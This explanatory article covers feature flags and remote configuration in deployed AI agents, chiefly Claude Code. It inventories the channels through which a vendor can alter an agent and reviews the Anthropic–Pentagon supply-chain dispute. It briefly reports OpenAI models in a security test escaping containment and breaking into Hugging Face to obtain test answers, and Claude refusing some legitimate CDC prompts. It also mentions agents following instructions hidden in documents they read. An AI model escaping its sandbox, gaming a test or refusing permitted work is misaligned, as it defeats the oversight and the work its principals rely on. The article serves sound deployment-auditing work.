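# Remote configuration and feature flags in deployed AI agents: who can change an agent after it is installed

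## How software can change after it is installed

Remote configuration lets an installed program fetch values from a server and adjust its behaviour to match. A feature flag is a named remote value that turns a behaviour on or off, for all installations or only for some. Developers of websites and phone apps have used both for years, and some makers of AI agents now do too. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as editing files or running commands on its user's computer. With remote configuration, the maker can change what the agent does on that computer without anyone installing an update.

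The control plane of installed software is the set of systems and accounts that decide how the software behaves. For an agent, it can include the vendor's flag servers, the administrators of the organisation that deploys the agent, and outside suppliers whose tools the agent uses. Someone who examines only the installed program therefore cannot fully tell whether the agent is under control.

### Deploying and releasing

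Deploying code means putting it on the machines that will run it, while releasing a behaviour means making it available to users. Shore observes in *Feature Flags* that many teams do both at once, so users get whatever the team deploys. A feature flag lets developers release a behaviour after deploying its code. They wrap the new code in a condition, deploy it switched off, and switch it on days or months later without deploying anything more.

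Build flags, switches that include or leave out parts of a program when developers compile it, go back several decades, as Hammant notes in *Some thoughts on toggles* (2019). An early account of flipping switches in code that is already running is *Flipping Out* (2009), from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where Ross Harmes led a frontend team. All of Flickr's developers committed to one shared line of code, which went to production several times a day, so they could not hold back the code for a feature that took months to build. Harmes's team put such features behind a setting that was false on the public servers and true on the development ones. To launch a feature, they changed false to true, which turned on code that had been on the servers for months. They could also turn features on for individual users with a "flipper". A Flickr operations memo of the same year, reprinted in Kitchen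 Soap's *Convincing management that cooperation and collaboration was worth it* (2012), calls the launch of a redesigned homepage boring because the new page had already been pulling its data, unseen, for ten days.

In *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (2017), the software consultant Pete Hodgson later sorted flags into four types by how long they last and how often the on-or-off decision varies. Release toggles hide unfinished work and should last a week or two. Experiment toggles split users into groups for comparison and stay fixed for hours or weeks, until the results are statistically significant. Ops toggles let the people running a system quickly shut off or degrade part of it. Permissioning toggles give certain users, such as paying customers, features that others lack, and may last for years.

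A flag can change type over time. In Hodgson's hypothetical example, a shop's "recommended products" panel starts behind a release toggle, moves to an experiment toggle, and ends up behind an ops toggle for days of heavy traffic. Control of the flag also shifts, from developers editing a file to product staff using a web page. Hodgson prefers to keep flag settings in the same repository as the code when possible, because changes to the settings then go through the same tests as changes to the code. He makes an exception for flags that operators must flip quickly, and remote configuration suits those flags best.

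Flags also accumulate. Chandratre and Datar (2026) report in *Automating Feature-Flag Cleanup at Scale with a Multi-Agent LLM System* that the delivery company DoorDash has more than 60,000 flags in about 623 code repositories and creates about 2,300 more each month. They found over a thousand stale flags, which remained in the code with their branches after their features had fully shipped. A stale flag leaves a dormant code path that someone can reactivate by accident.

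Flickr's switches sat on its own servers, but a program on a user's laptop has to fetch its settings over the network, and several companies sell services that do this. Google describes Remote Config, part of its Firebase platform for app developers, as a way to change an app's behaviour and appearance without requiring users to download an update.

### One flag, step by step

Suppose an installed program contains a new way of searching files, controlled by a flag called "new-file-search". When the program starts, a small library inside it contacts the flag server and identifies the installation, usually by sending an ID and some attributes. LaunchDarkly, which sells flag services, lets its customers target individuals, device types, regions and operating system versions, among other things.

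The server then goes down a list of targeting rules and uses the first one that matches. Statsig, another such service, checks overrides for specific identifiers first, then overrides for segments of users, then groups held back for comparison, and finally the general rules, according to its *How Evaluation Works*. A single override at the top of the list can therefore give one named installation a different value from every other installation.

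For programs on users' devices, Statsig evaluates the rules on its own servers and returns the results. When code runs on a customer's servers, Statsig's library keeps the entire set of rules in memory and evaluates them there.

The program caches the values it receives. LaunchDarkly's libraries hold flag values in memory with no expiry date and keep using them if the connection drops. Firebase separates fetching a value from activating it. Firebase (2026) advises developers to have the app activate, at each launch, the values it fetched during the previous session, and fetch new ones in the background. This prevents settings from changing while a user is in the middle of a task, but changes take effect one session late.

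If no answer comes and the cache is empty, the program uses a default written in its own code. OpenFeature's *Flag Evaluation API*, an open standard for flag libraries, requires each request for a flag's value to include a default, which the library must return on a network failure or any other error instead of crashing the program. The standard also advises against writing log messages during evaluation, since one missing flag could flood the logs, and leaves developers to add their own logging. A program may therefore fall back to its defaults without logging it. Developers can usually request the reason for a value along with the value itself. Cloudflare's *Evaluation reasons and error codes* lists separate codes for a matching rule, a percentage split, and a flag whose rules all failed to match.

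How soon a change arrives depends on whether the program checks for it or the server sends it. With polling, the program checks for new values at intervals. The libraries of ConfigCat, another supplier, check every 60 seconds by default, while Firebase's check at most once every 12 hours by default, according to Firebase's *Get started* guide. With pushing, the server sends each change over a connection that the program keeps open. LaunchDarkly does this by default. Firebase also offers a combination of the two, in which listening apps receive a signal that their values are out of date and then fetch the new ones. Open connections drain batteries, which is one reason for phone apps to poll.

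The delay matters most for a kill switch, a remote value or command meant to disable a feature or a whole product immediately. GitHub's *How we ship code faster and safer with feature flags* (2021) reports that the company's engineers can disable a change in seconds, whereas rolling back a deployment could take minutes. GitHub was describing a website on its own servers, but installed software can take longer to respond. A laptop that polls every 12 hours may run the faulty feature for another 12 hours, and a laptop that is offline will run it until it reconnects.

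A program that can't get its configuration may be designed to run anyway (fail open) or refuse to run (fail closed). Developers make a similar choice when they set each flag's default. Suppose the coded default of "new-file-search" is "on" and the vendor has used the flag to turn the feature off. If a machine starts up without reaching the server and has no saved copy of the server's last response, the feature comes back on. ConfigCat recommends choosing each fallback by the consequences of failing open or failing closed, which is sensible but requires someone to think through those consequences for every flag.

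### Two users, one version, two products

Vendors seldom need to give everyone a change on the same day. In a staged rollout, they release it to a small share of installations, watch for problems, and widen the share if none appear. They usually choose that share by arithmetic, which explains much of the confusion among users of the same program when they compare their experiences.

The flag service joins the installation's identifier to the flag's name and runs the result through a hash function, which turns text into a large number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. It divides that number by 10,000, and the remainder, from 0 to 9,999, is the installation's bucket. A 5% rollout takes the first 5% of the buckets, 0 to 499, so an installation in bucket 312 gets the change. Statsig uses 10,000 buckets for its flags, and Tyler VanHaren, writing for the company, confirms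 that a rollout takes them from the bottom up. LaunchDarkly uses 100,000, which allows shares as small as a fraction of a percent.

With 40,000 installations, a 5% rollout reaches about 2,000, give or take a few dozen by chance. Widening it to 20% adds buckets 500 to 1,999 and keeps the original installations in the rollout. If the vendor drops the rollout to zero and later restores it under the same rule, the same installations get the change again. Nobody has to store a list of them, because anyone who has an installation's identifier and the rule can work out whether it is included.

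Now add a second flag, also at 5%. Because the flag's name goes into the hash, an installation's bucket for one flag has no bearing on its bucket for the other, as LaunchDarkly's *Percentage rollouts* explains. Of the 2,000 installations with the first change, about 5% also have the second:

40,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 100

About 1,900 installations have only the first change, another 1,900 have only the second, 100 have both, and 36,100 have neither. All 40,000 report the same version number, even though they are effectively four different products. If the hash did not include the flag's name, the same 2,000 installations would get both changes and would also be first in every later rollout.

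Each on/off flag doubles the number of possible configurations, so twenty flags allow 1,048,576. Hodgson points out that most flags do not interact, and he thinks a team only needs to test the settings it expects to have live and the ones it would fall back to. This advice is reasonable when each flag chooses between two pieces of code that somebody wrote and can read.

### What changes when the program is an agent

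A language model by itself produces only text. It becomes an agent through its harness, the software that assembles its prompts, offers it tools and enforces permissions. Anthropic makes this distinction in the glossary for its coding agent, where Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Bolin (2026) uses "harness" in the same sense for OpenAI's Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Raschka argues in *Components of A Coding Agent* that in many applications the surrounding system matters as much as the model.

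The harness begins each request to the model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before anything the user has typed. Willison calls such prompts "invisible" in *How coding agents work*, and most users will never read one. The harness also gives the model a list of tools, with descriptions, for tasks such as reading a file, editing it, running a command or searching the web. More tools can come from a tool server, a separate program that usually uses an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). When a user asks the agent to fix failing tests, the model picks a tool, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model picks the next one, perhaps dozens of times.

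A permission mode determines which of these actions the agent may take without asking its user. An organisation can set that mode and much else through managed settings, which override the user's own. Administrators often install managed settings with mobile device management (MDM), software that configures, locks or erases a company's devices.

A server could supply each of these parts, and the consequences differ from those in an ordinary app for two reasons. The first is that an agent can access more. Firebase's example of a remote parameter is a colour theme for a seasonal promotion. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that an agent in a terminal can use any command its user could run. This gives it access to the user's files, code repositories and any account that the command line is already signed in to.

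Changing a prompt also has less predictable effects than switching between two pieces of tested code. Suppose a vendor remotely removes the sentence "Ask before deleting files that the user has not mentioned" from a system prompt to reduce interruptions. The program's code stays the same, but the model now processes slightly different text along with the rest of the request, and nobody can tell from the code which files it will delete without asking. The vendor can find out only by running the agent many times, with the sentence and without it.

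A changed default can matter just as much, because it can determine whether a person or a model reviews a shell command before it runs. When Anthropic launched auto mode, in which a second model reviews most of the agent's actions in place of the user, developers had to switch it on with a command-line option, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Since version 2.1.283, ordinary terminal sessions on every plan have started in auto mode unless someone sets another mode. Anthropic's *Permission modes* page documents the change by version number, and the program shows a notice the first time, so this was not a silent remote edit.

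The same page also shows how remote control can benefit the user. Anthropic can turn auto mode off from its servers, after which new sessions start in the mode that asks the user. Where Anthropic's server reviews the agent's actions, the review fails closed, meaning that an action that gets no verdict does not run. A vendor without remote control would have to wait for users to install an update while a dangerous behaviour continued. This is the strongest case for remote configuration, and a policy that simply cuts an agent off from its vendor's servers removes this protection along with the risks.

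### In what sense the control plane is hidden

Configuration values are often not secret. Firebase warns developers not to put confidential data in Remote Config, because end users can access any parameter available to their copy of the app. But users may get no notice when a value changes, because no installer runs, the version number can stay the same, and the program doesn't have to display a message.

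In its policies, Firebase tells developers not to use Remote Config for updates that should require a user's authorization, because doing so could make people see the app as untrustworthy. The developer decides which updates those are. Hodgson recommends that any system with flags expose their current state, just as it exposes its version number, but he has in mind people who operate their own company's servers. Someone who runs another company's agent on a laptop can see the state of its flags only if the vendor chooses to build a way to display it.

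When the server evaluates the rules and sends only the results, even a full display of the values would not show how widely each one applies. A user who sees that "new-file-search" is on cannot tell from the machine whether it is on for everyone, for one installation in twenty, or for that installation alone.

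## Listing what the vendor can change

An inventory of a vendor's channels should record what the vendor can change through each one, how soon a change arrives, what the user sees, and how to turn the channel off. Claude Code is a good worked example because Anthropic documents most of this, though across several pages that are not always consistent. Its channels are program updates, the prompt text and defaults inside those updates, feature flags, the model that a given model name refers to, and checks that run on Anthropic's servers.

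### Updates, and the prompts and defaults they carry

An update can change anything in the program, and updates come often. *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), from Releasebot, which collects software makers' release notes, lists five versions released between 21 November and 3 December. Each has its own version number, so updates are the easiest channel to watch. Reading the notes is harder, since version 2.1.333 alone has well over a hundred items, most of them small fixes.

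Some of those items change permissions. In its changelog for 9 November, Anthropic (2026) lists two changes to mods, which are add-ons that Claude can write for itself during a session. In auto mode, mods that Claude writes now switch on without asking the user. A mod's own tool calls also no longer raise a permission prompt, even where the user has written a rule that requires one. Rules that forbid an action still apply, as does the organisation's policy. Users who relied on "ask first" rules had to notice two lines in a long list to learn of the change.

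Prompt text mostly ships with the program too, and its effects are harder to judge from a release note. On 6 November Anthropic changed what Claude reads after a safeguard stops a subagent, a helper started by the main agent. Claude used to do the subagent's work itself. Anthropic now instructs it to retry with a narrower request or inform the user, which is probably an improvement.

A change to the system prompt can also apply to only some customers. Many companies use Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, and some give their copy of the model a custom name. On 27 October, Claude Code began sending a shorter system prompt on these services whenever it did not recognise the model's name. Two companies running the same model could therefore get different system prompts because one uses a custom name. Version 2.1.330 extended the shorter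 prompt to unrecognised names that contain "sonnet" or "haiku", according to Releasebot. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_SIMPLE_SYSTEM_PROMPT=0` keeps the full prompt.

Anthropic notes that since 14 October, the session transcripts Claude Code saves on the user's machine have included the system prompt, tools and parameters of every request. Users can compare transcripts from before and after an update to find wording changes that no release note mentions. The transcripts only cover what left the machine, not what a server then did with the request.

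A user can stop automatic updates by setting `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER`, or block manual updates as well by setting `DISABLE_UPDATES`. Anthropic's *Environment variables* recommends `DISABLE_UPDATES` for organisations that distribute their own copies. Most of Claude Code's opt-outs are environment variables, which are named values that a program reads from the system it runs on. A user who stops updates misses fixes and, before long, new models. Opus 5.5 needs version 2.1.280 or later, and Haiku 5.5 needs 2.1.293. Anthropic can also still change the flags and the server-side checks.

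### What depends on flags

Anthropic publishes a list of the features that a session loses when it does not fetch feature flags. Some are conveniences, such as controlling a session from another device (Remote Control), exchanging messages with sessions on other machines, reading comments on a page that Claude has published, and running the command that finds unused skills. The session also loses the advisor, a second model that the main one can consult.

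Other entries affect how the agent works. On Windows machines with Git Bash installed, one flag controls whether many users get the PowerShell tool by default, which affects which shell runs the agent's commands. Another flag selects a newer version of the code that talks to tool servers. A third makes Claude Code leave out tools whose descriptions Anthropic's servers would reject. Without it, Claude Code sends the faulty description and the whole request fails.

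In September 2026, flags also affected whether a person or a model reviewed the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode, where a model reviews actions, only if Claude Code had fetched its flags. Without flags, they started in Manual mode, which asks the user before most edits and commands. Sessions on Enterprise plans, API accounts and cloud providers also started in Manual mode. Users who turned flags off therefore kept the prompts, perhaps unintentionally.

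That no longer works, because version 2.1.283 made auto mode the built-in starting mode on every plan. The change also covers sessions in VS Code (Microsoft's code editor, where Claude Code runs as an extension) and on the cloud providers, whose sessions do not normally fetch flags. The exception Anthropic describes is that organisations with its configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in Manual. A company that switched flags off in September and confirmed that sessions started in Manual mode could find its developers in auto mode after an update, even though it had not changed its flag setting.

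The published list names features that disappear when fetching stops. It does not give every flag, its current value or the share of users who have it. A flag that lengthened a timeout or changed one sentence of a prompt would have no obvious place on the list, because turning it off would remove no feature. Several listed features add a tool and its description, so flags can change the model's input even if none of them changes the system prompt.

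Flag values can depend on the user's account details. Until version 2.1.227 of Claude Code, if a session started with an expired login token, its flags were set without taking the user's subscription plan into account. As a result, some customers on the Max plan could see a prompt to buy extra usage credits they did not need, according to *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.227*, a copy of the release notes. The fault was small, but it affected what users saw when nothing on their machines had changed except that a login had expired.

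### Which sessions skip the fetch

Claude Code does not fetch flags in sessions on Bedrock, Google Cloud, Foundry or Anthropic's platform on Amazon's cloud, unless another company's product has Claude Code built in and manages the connection. It also does not fetch them in sessions that go through a Claude apps gateway, a relay that an organisation runs between its developers and the model.

Other installations skip Claude Code's remote flags because someone has set one of four environment variables: `DISABLE_GROWTHBOOK`, `DISABLE_TELEMETRY`, `DO_NOT_TRACK` or `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC`. The first is named after the flag service, but the other three look like privacy settings. Many command-line programs honour `DO_NOT_TRACK`, so a developer may have set it years ago for another program without knowing that it also blocks Claude Code's flags.

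Anthropic warns that `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` counts as set whenever it has any value, so an administrator who writes `DISABLE_TELEMETRY=0` to leave telemetry on instead turns off both telemetry and feature flags. Setting `DO_NOT_TRACK=0` does leave both on.

Since 26 October, the VS Code extension has also started Claude Code with `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` set when telemetry is off in VS Code's own settings. A developer who uses both the terminal and the editor on one laptop may therefore have feature flags in one but not the other. An inventory has to record how each session starts as well as which program is installed on each machine.

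### The first session and the second

A feature that depends on a flag can be missing in the first session after Claude Code is installed, or after an upgrade that adds the feature. Claude Code fetches the flags during that session, and the feature is available in the next one. Under the September rules, the permission mode could differ in the same way: the first session would ask the user about each action, and the second would start in auto mode. Firebase recommends much the same order to app developers, with values fetched in one session and applied in the next.

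A tester who runs only one session of a newly installed version before approving an agent sees a state that most users will pass through once. The test should cover at least two sessions, and the report should record whether fetching was on in each. Automated runs complicate this because, after a fresh installation, a non-interactive session may receive its flags early enough to use them immediately.

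### The model behind a name

Users of Claude Code can choose a model by an alias, such as `opus` or `sonnet`. Anthropic's *Model configuration* explains that aliases point to the recommended version and change over time. Older versions of the program resolve the same alias to older models, so these changes seem to arrive mainly with updates. On the cloud providers, Claude Code has also loaded model settings from a signed file on Anthropic's download server since 26 October. The changelog entry does not specify what the file can change, so it belongs in the inventory as a live channel. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_MODEL_CATALOG=off` turns it off.

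Anthropic advises users who want to stay on one model version to give the model's full name, but that has not always been enough. Before version 2.1.257, picking Fable, Anthropic's most capable line of models, saved the exact name `claude-fable-5` in the user's settings. For users connected directly to Anthropic, later versions replaced that name with the alias `fable`, which then meant Fable 5.1. The startup screen showed "(auto-updated)" once.

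On 9 November, Fable 5.2 became the default Fable model, and Claude Code again moved users' saved choices, this time from Fable 5.1 to the alias. The change was immediate on Pro and Max plans but required the organisation's approval on Team and Enterprise plans. Someone who chose Fable 5 in the summer could therefore be running Fable 5.2 without having chosen a new model. Users can return to Fable 5.1 by entering `/model claude-fable-5-1`.

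The first of these rewrites did not change exact model names in project and managed settings, so those settings are a better place to pin a model than a personal choice from the menu. Variables such as `ANTHROPIC_DEFAULT_OPUS_MODEL` fix which model each alias refers to. Administrators can also block model versions, but Anthropic warns that an allowed-model entry for `claude-opus-5` also permits Opus 5.5 unless they ask for exact matching. Agent versions before 2.1.283 ignore that request.

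Moving a model alias can change an agent's permission mode as well as the quality of its answers. Version 2.1.332 moved `sonnet` on Google Cloud and Foundry from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5.5. Auto mode does not support Sonnet 4.5, so those sessions had been starting in Manual mode regardless of the built-in default. On the newer model, they start in auto mode unless someone has set a mode. Releasebot reproduces Anthropic's notice of the change, which includes the setting that prevents it. The change of model in effect removed the user's approval prompts, which readers could not have predicted from a list that kept models and permissions in separate rows.

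Claude Code displays a warning at the start of an interactive session if a model is due for retirement or has been remapped to a newer one. Automated runs write the same warning to their error output, unless they use the JSON formats that scripts usually read. Those scripts can find the model that actually ran in the `modelUsage` field, which anyone who runs Claude Code unattended should log.

### Checks on Anthropic's servers

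In auto mode, Claude Code can have actions reviewed in two ways, neither of which runs on the user's machine. It can send its own requests to the reviewing model, called the classifier (Claude Sonnet 5 by default), or it can have Anthropic's server check the actions as part of the session's ordinary model requests. They differ in who controls the reviewer. Since October, users have been able to choose the model for Claude Code's own review requests with `CLAUDE_CODE_AUTO_MODE_MODEL`, but the variable has no effect on the server's review.

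Anthropic is introducing the server's review in stages. For direct connections, whether it is on depends on the type of session, the version and the stage of the rollout, so two colleagues with the same version may have different reviewers. The "Auto mode server" line in the `/status` display shows which reviewer is in use. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_AUTO_MODE_SERVER` to 1 turns the server's review on early for most direct connections, and setting it to 0 turns it off. Since 6 November, a project's files and plugins cannot turn it back on if the user has turned it off elsewhere, which removes one way a downloaded project could control which reviewer is used.

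The server can switch auto mode off for everyone or refuse it to a single account. Anthropic notes that a session that receives either response stays out of auto mode until it ends, even if Anthropic restores the feature before then.

Two further checks affect what the agent reads and which model it uses. In its engineering post on auto mode, Anthropic describes a probe on its servers that scans files, web pages and command output for hidden instructions before they enter the agent's context. Separate safety classifiers check requests to the Fable models. When they flag a request, most often one about cybersecurity or biology, Claude Code can switch to another model. Since version 2.1.332, Claude Code has kept a line visible at the bottom of the screen while a session is on a different model for this reason.

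The vendor can change a server-side check between one request and the next, because nothing has to be installed on the laptop first. This lets the vendor respond quickly to a new kind of attack. It also means that an organisation can't keep the reviewer unchanged by staying on one version of the program, and that the results of last month's test of auto mode may no longer apply.

### What it costs to refuse flags

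On 6 November Anthropic added `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS`, which stops flag fetching without turning off telemetry. Every flag then takes the default written in the program. This suits a company that wants to refuse remote changes but still send Anthropic usage data and error reports. According to the September documentation, `DISABLE_GROWTHBOOK` already did much the same. The changelog does not explain how the two differ, but the new name makes the setting's purpose clearer.

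The same release also changed auto mode. Since version 2.1.282, sessions without flags had sent actions to the server for review by default, and Claude Code's own classifier could decide if the server could not check an action. From 6 November, sessions with flags or telemetry off no longer have that fallback, so Claude Code either asks the user about an action the server can't check or denies it. Anthropic exempts Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry, and anyone who wants to keep the built-in classifier can set `CLAUDE_CODE_AUTO_MODE_SERVER=0`.

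This arrangement is safer for a person at the keyboard, because an unchecked action now waits for their answer. An overnight job has nobody to answer, so it may stop making progress. Companies that route requests through their own gateway are most at risk, because the server cannot help if the gateway strips out the review results.

The documentation leaves some doubt about how this works. In a later version of its permissions page, from 24 November, Anthropic still says that Claude Code falls back to its own classifier when the server does not review a session, and makes no exception for sessions without flags. The two accounts might describe different cases. A deployer can check which one applies by starting a session with flags off, reading the "Auto mode server" line, and having Claude run a harmless web request with debug logging on. If the log contains `classifier_request_started`,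 Claude Code's own classifier did the review.

Users who refuse flags also lose fewer features than they did in September. During October and early November, Anthropic extended several features to sessions without telemetry or flags, including guided setup for auto mode, a tool for monitoring long-running commands, and background handling of slow tool-server jobs. The September list of unavailable features still included Remote Control and the advisor.

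For most organisations, it is better to accept the flags and set the important values explicitly. In a terminal, Claude Code takes its permission mode from the command line first, then from a settings file, and only then from its built-in default, so a mode in a settings file overrides a default that a flag or an update might change. In VS Code, according to the September documentation, the extension ignored the permission mode in settings files when flags were off, so it is safer to set the mode in the extension's own setting, `claudeCode.initialPermissionMode`. Refusing flags altogether closes only one of the five channels, but it makes more sense where two runs must be comparable, as in an evaluation, or where every change needs approval in advance.

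### Other agents

In OpenAI's Codex, the command `codex features list` shows every known flag, its maturity stage and whether it is on, according to *Codex CLI Feature Flags in v0.135* (Vaughan, 2026). Two related commands turn a flag on or off and save the choice in a file on the user's machine. The flags control important behavior, including how Codex runs shell commands and coordinates several agents. A list like this makes an inventory much easier to start, but it shows the state of one machine and does not show whether a server can change a default later.

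None of these answers carries over to GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini CLI or a consumer agent that books and buys things for its user. Each needs its own inventory, built from its vendor's documentation. The inventory should answer the same questions that mattered for Claude Code: whether the program fetches settings apart from its updates, whether a privacy option also stops that fetch, whether a saved model name can change, and which safety check applies when the fetch fails. If the vendor has published no answer, the entry should read "undocumented", because "none" would imply an assurance the vendor has not given.

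For Claude Code, the completed inventory looks like this.

| Channel | What Anthropic can change | How soon it arrives | What the user sees | How to turn it off, and the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program updates | Anything in the program, including when it asks permission | When the machine installs the new version | A new version number and a changelog | `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER` or `DISABLE_UPDATES`; fixes and new models stop |
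| Prompt text and defaults | Standing instructions, tool descriptions, starting permission mode | Mostly with an update | Some changelog entries; the full prompt in local transcripts | Set the permission mode explicitly; for most prompt text, stay on an old version |
| Feature flags | Available features and tools, the Windows shell, some defaults | New features can appear one session after an upgrade | A feature appears or is missing; the version number stays the same | `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS`; Remote Control and other features go, and auto mode may ask or deny more often |
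| Model behind a name | Which model answers and, through that, whether auto mode is available | Mainly with an update; on cloud providers possibly through a downloaded file | A startup notice, sometimes shown once; `modelUsage` in automated runs | Full model names in project or managed settings; someone must move them before the model retires |
| Server-side checks | Which actions run, whether auto mode is available, which model handles a flagged request | Possibly from one request to the next | Denials, the `/status` display, a line at the bottom of the screen | `CLAUDE_CODE_AUTO_MODE_SERVER=0` for the action review only; Claude Code's own classifier takes over |

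## Establishing who can order a change and what they must disclose

Besides knowing the channels through which a change can reach an agent, a deployer needs to know who can order a change and whether they must tell the people affected. For most agents, five groups have some power to order changes: the vendor's staff, the company that runs the vendor's flag service, the customer's own administrators, the operators of outside tools, and governments.

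### Who holds the control plane

The vendor's staff can use every channel. An engineer may ship an update, for example, or a product manager may widen a rollout. Customers seldom know how many employees can make these changes or who has to approve them.

A flag supplier runs the machines that apply the vendor's rules, so a fault or an intruder on those machines could change an agent without any decision by the vendor.

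The customer's administrators control the managed settings. Vendors sometimes leave a decision to them, as Anthropic did when it let Team and Enterprise organisations approve the move from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. An employee may find an administrator's change as hard to see as a vendor's.

Whoever operates a tool server can change what its tools do and how it describes them to the model. The operator can do this on its own machines, without asking the agent's vendor or the customer.

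Governments rarely have a login to any of these systems, but they can order a company that has one to make the change. They can also bar their own departments and contractors from using a product.

### Whether the vendor should keep this power

The main argument for leaving the power with vendors is speed. A vendor sees failures across all its customers and may discover a dangerous behaviour before any single customer does. It can then use its own servers to turn off the feature responsible, as Anthropic can with auto mode.

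However, a remote switch only stops software that still responds to it. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Casalboni (2026) argues in *The AI Kill Switch you actually need* that no feature flag would have stopped this, because the failure was in the infrastructure meant to contain the models. He works for Unleash, a company that sells feature flags, so the admission runs against his employer's interest.

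Consent is one of the arguments on the other side. In November, Anthropic overrode users' "ask first" rules for mods. Those users had accepted automatic updates, but that is weak evidence that they agreed to this change.

Customers also depend on choices the vendor makes for someone else. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. The agency had to ask its supplier for help before it could do some of its work. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and a federal court later found no sign of malice or negligence.

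A vendor can also misuse this power by singling out one installation. An employee can use it without permission, as xAI said happened when its chatbot Grok began giving off-topic political replies in May 2025.

Vendors have good reason to restrict an agent immediately, but they seldom need to widen its permissions at an hour's notice. A sensible default lets the vendor restrict the agent first and explain soon afterwards, but requires the customer's agreement before the agent can do more. Restrictions can also disrupt work, for example when an agent suddenly starts asking for approval and stalls an overnight job, so they should come with a notice and a fallback.

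### When a competitor buys the flag service

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it was buying the feature-flag service Statsig. OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) describes OpenAI as an existing customer. Statsig's founder, Vijaye Raji, was to lead product engineering for ChatGPT and Codex. Statsig would keep operating independently and serving its other customers.

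Anthropic, a direct competitor of Statsig's buyer, was one of the companies using Statsig. According to an undated version of Anthropic's *Data usage* page, Claude Code connected to Statsig from users' machines to log speed, reliability and usage patterns, without code or file paths. The page does not mention flags. Anthropic's later documentation names a different service, GrowthBook, in the variable that turns flags off. The order of these events does not establish that the purchase caused the change.

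A company that buys a flag service acquires the systems that the service's customers use to control their products. Contracts and internal barriers can limit how it uses them, and nothing public suggests that OpenAI misused Statsig's position. But Claude Code's users had no part in the sale, and a deployer who had approved Claude Code in August 2025 would have had to read OpenAI's news page to learn of it. Buyers of agents should ask for a list of such suppliers and for notice when one is sold.

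Codex users can now also change flags through Codex itself, using a Statsig plugin that OpenAI offers. With the plugin, Codex can switch flags on or off, edit targeting rules and change configuration values. One sample request is to turn a feature on for all users. The plugin follows the permissions the user already has in Statsig, so it gives nobody new authority, but it puts a language model between the authorized person and the change. If Codex misreads a request, or follows instructions hidden in a document it has read, it can make any change that its user could make.

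The plugin can also serve a protective purpose, because a user can ask Codex which configuration values changed this week and which deserve a closer look. A buyer's list of who can change an agent may now have to include other agents.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most thorough public argument about a vendor's control over a deployed model comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's terms prohibited using the models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026.

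On 3 March, Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company's products from its systems. He relied on two statutes, so two courts heard the case.

The government's reasons came from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that the government also feared undisclosed guardrails could put troops and civilians at risk.

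Anthropic replied that it had no such access. U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out its evidence, which the government did not rebut:

- A deployed Claude Gov model is static. Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and cannot see the department's prompts.
- To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one that replaces it completely.
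- Cloud providers and the department test each new model before approving it for use. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.
- The ban on the two uses existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

The government then changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were writing that the true concern was Anthropic supplying a "poisoned" new version, not real-time access.

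Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and she read it as aimed at covert acts, not open disagreements over contract terms. She observed that many defence suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update if they chose to. Anthropic differed from them because it had questioned the department and criticised it in public, and she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its speech. She also found that the department had failed to explain why less drastic measures would not work.

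The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2-1 for the government in the other case on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a detailed account of the opinion. The second statute is broader and covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that this requires no bad motive.

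The majority also addressed Anthropic's statement that it has no back door or remote kill switch. The judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department could not keep using old versions forever. This is the strongest part of the opinion, and it applies well beyond the military. A customer can refuse a particular update but will eventually need a newer model, and the vendor decides how that model behaves.

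The department was already testing each model before use, which is the obvious safeguard. Tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, but Judge Lin noted that the government never explained in its record why its testing would fall short.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress meant deceptive acts. In her view, the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on how a customer may use its product. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

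In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, says the majority took "manipulate" to mean little more than to operate or control skilfully. By that definition, almost every vendor of an agent manipulates its product daily. Feature flags and server-side checks would be clearer examples of manipulation than anything Anthropic could do to Claude Gov.

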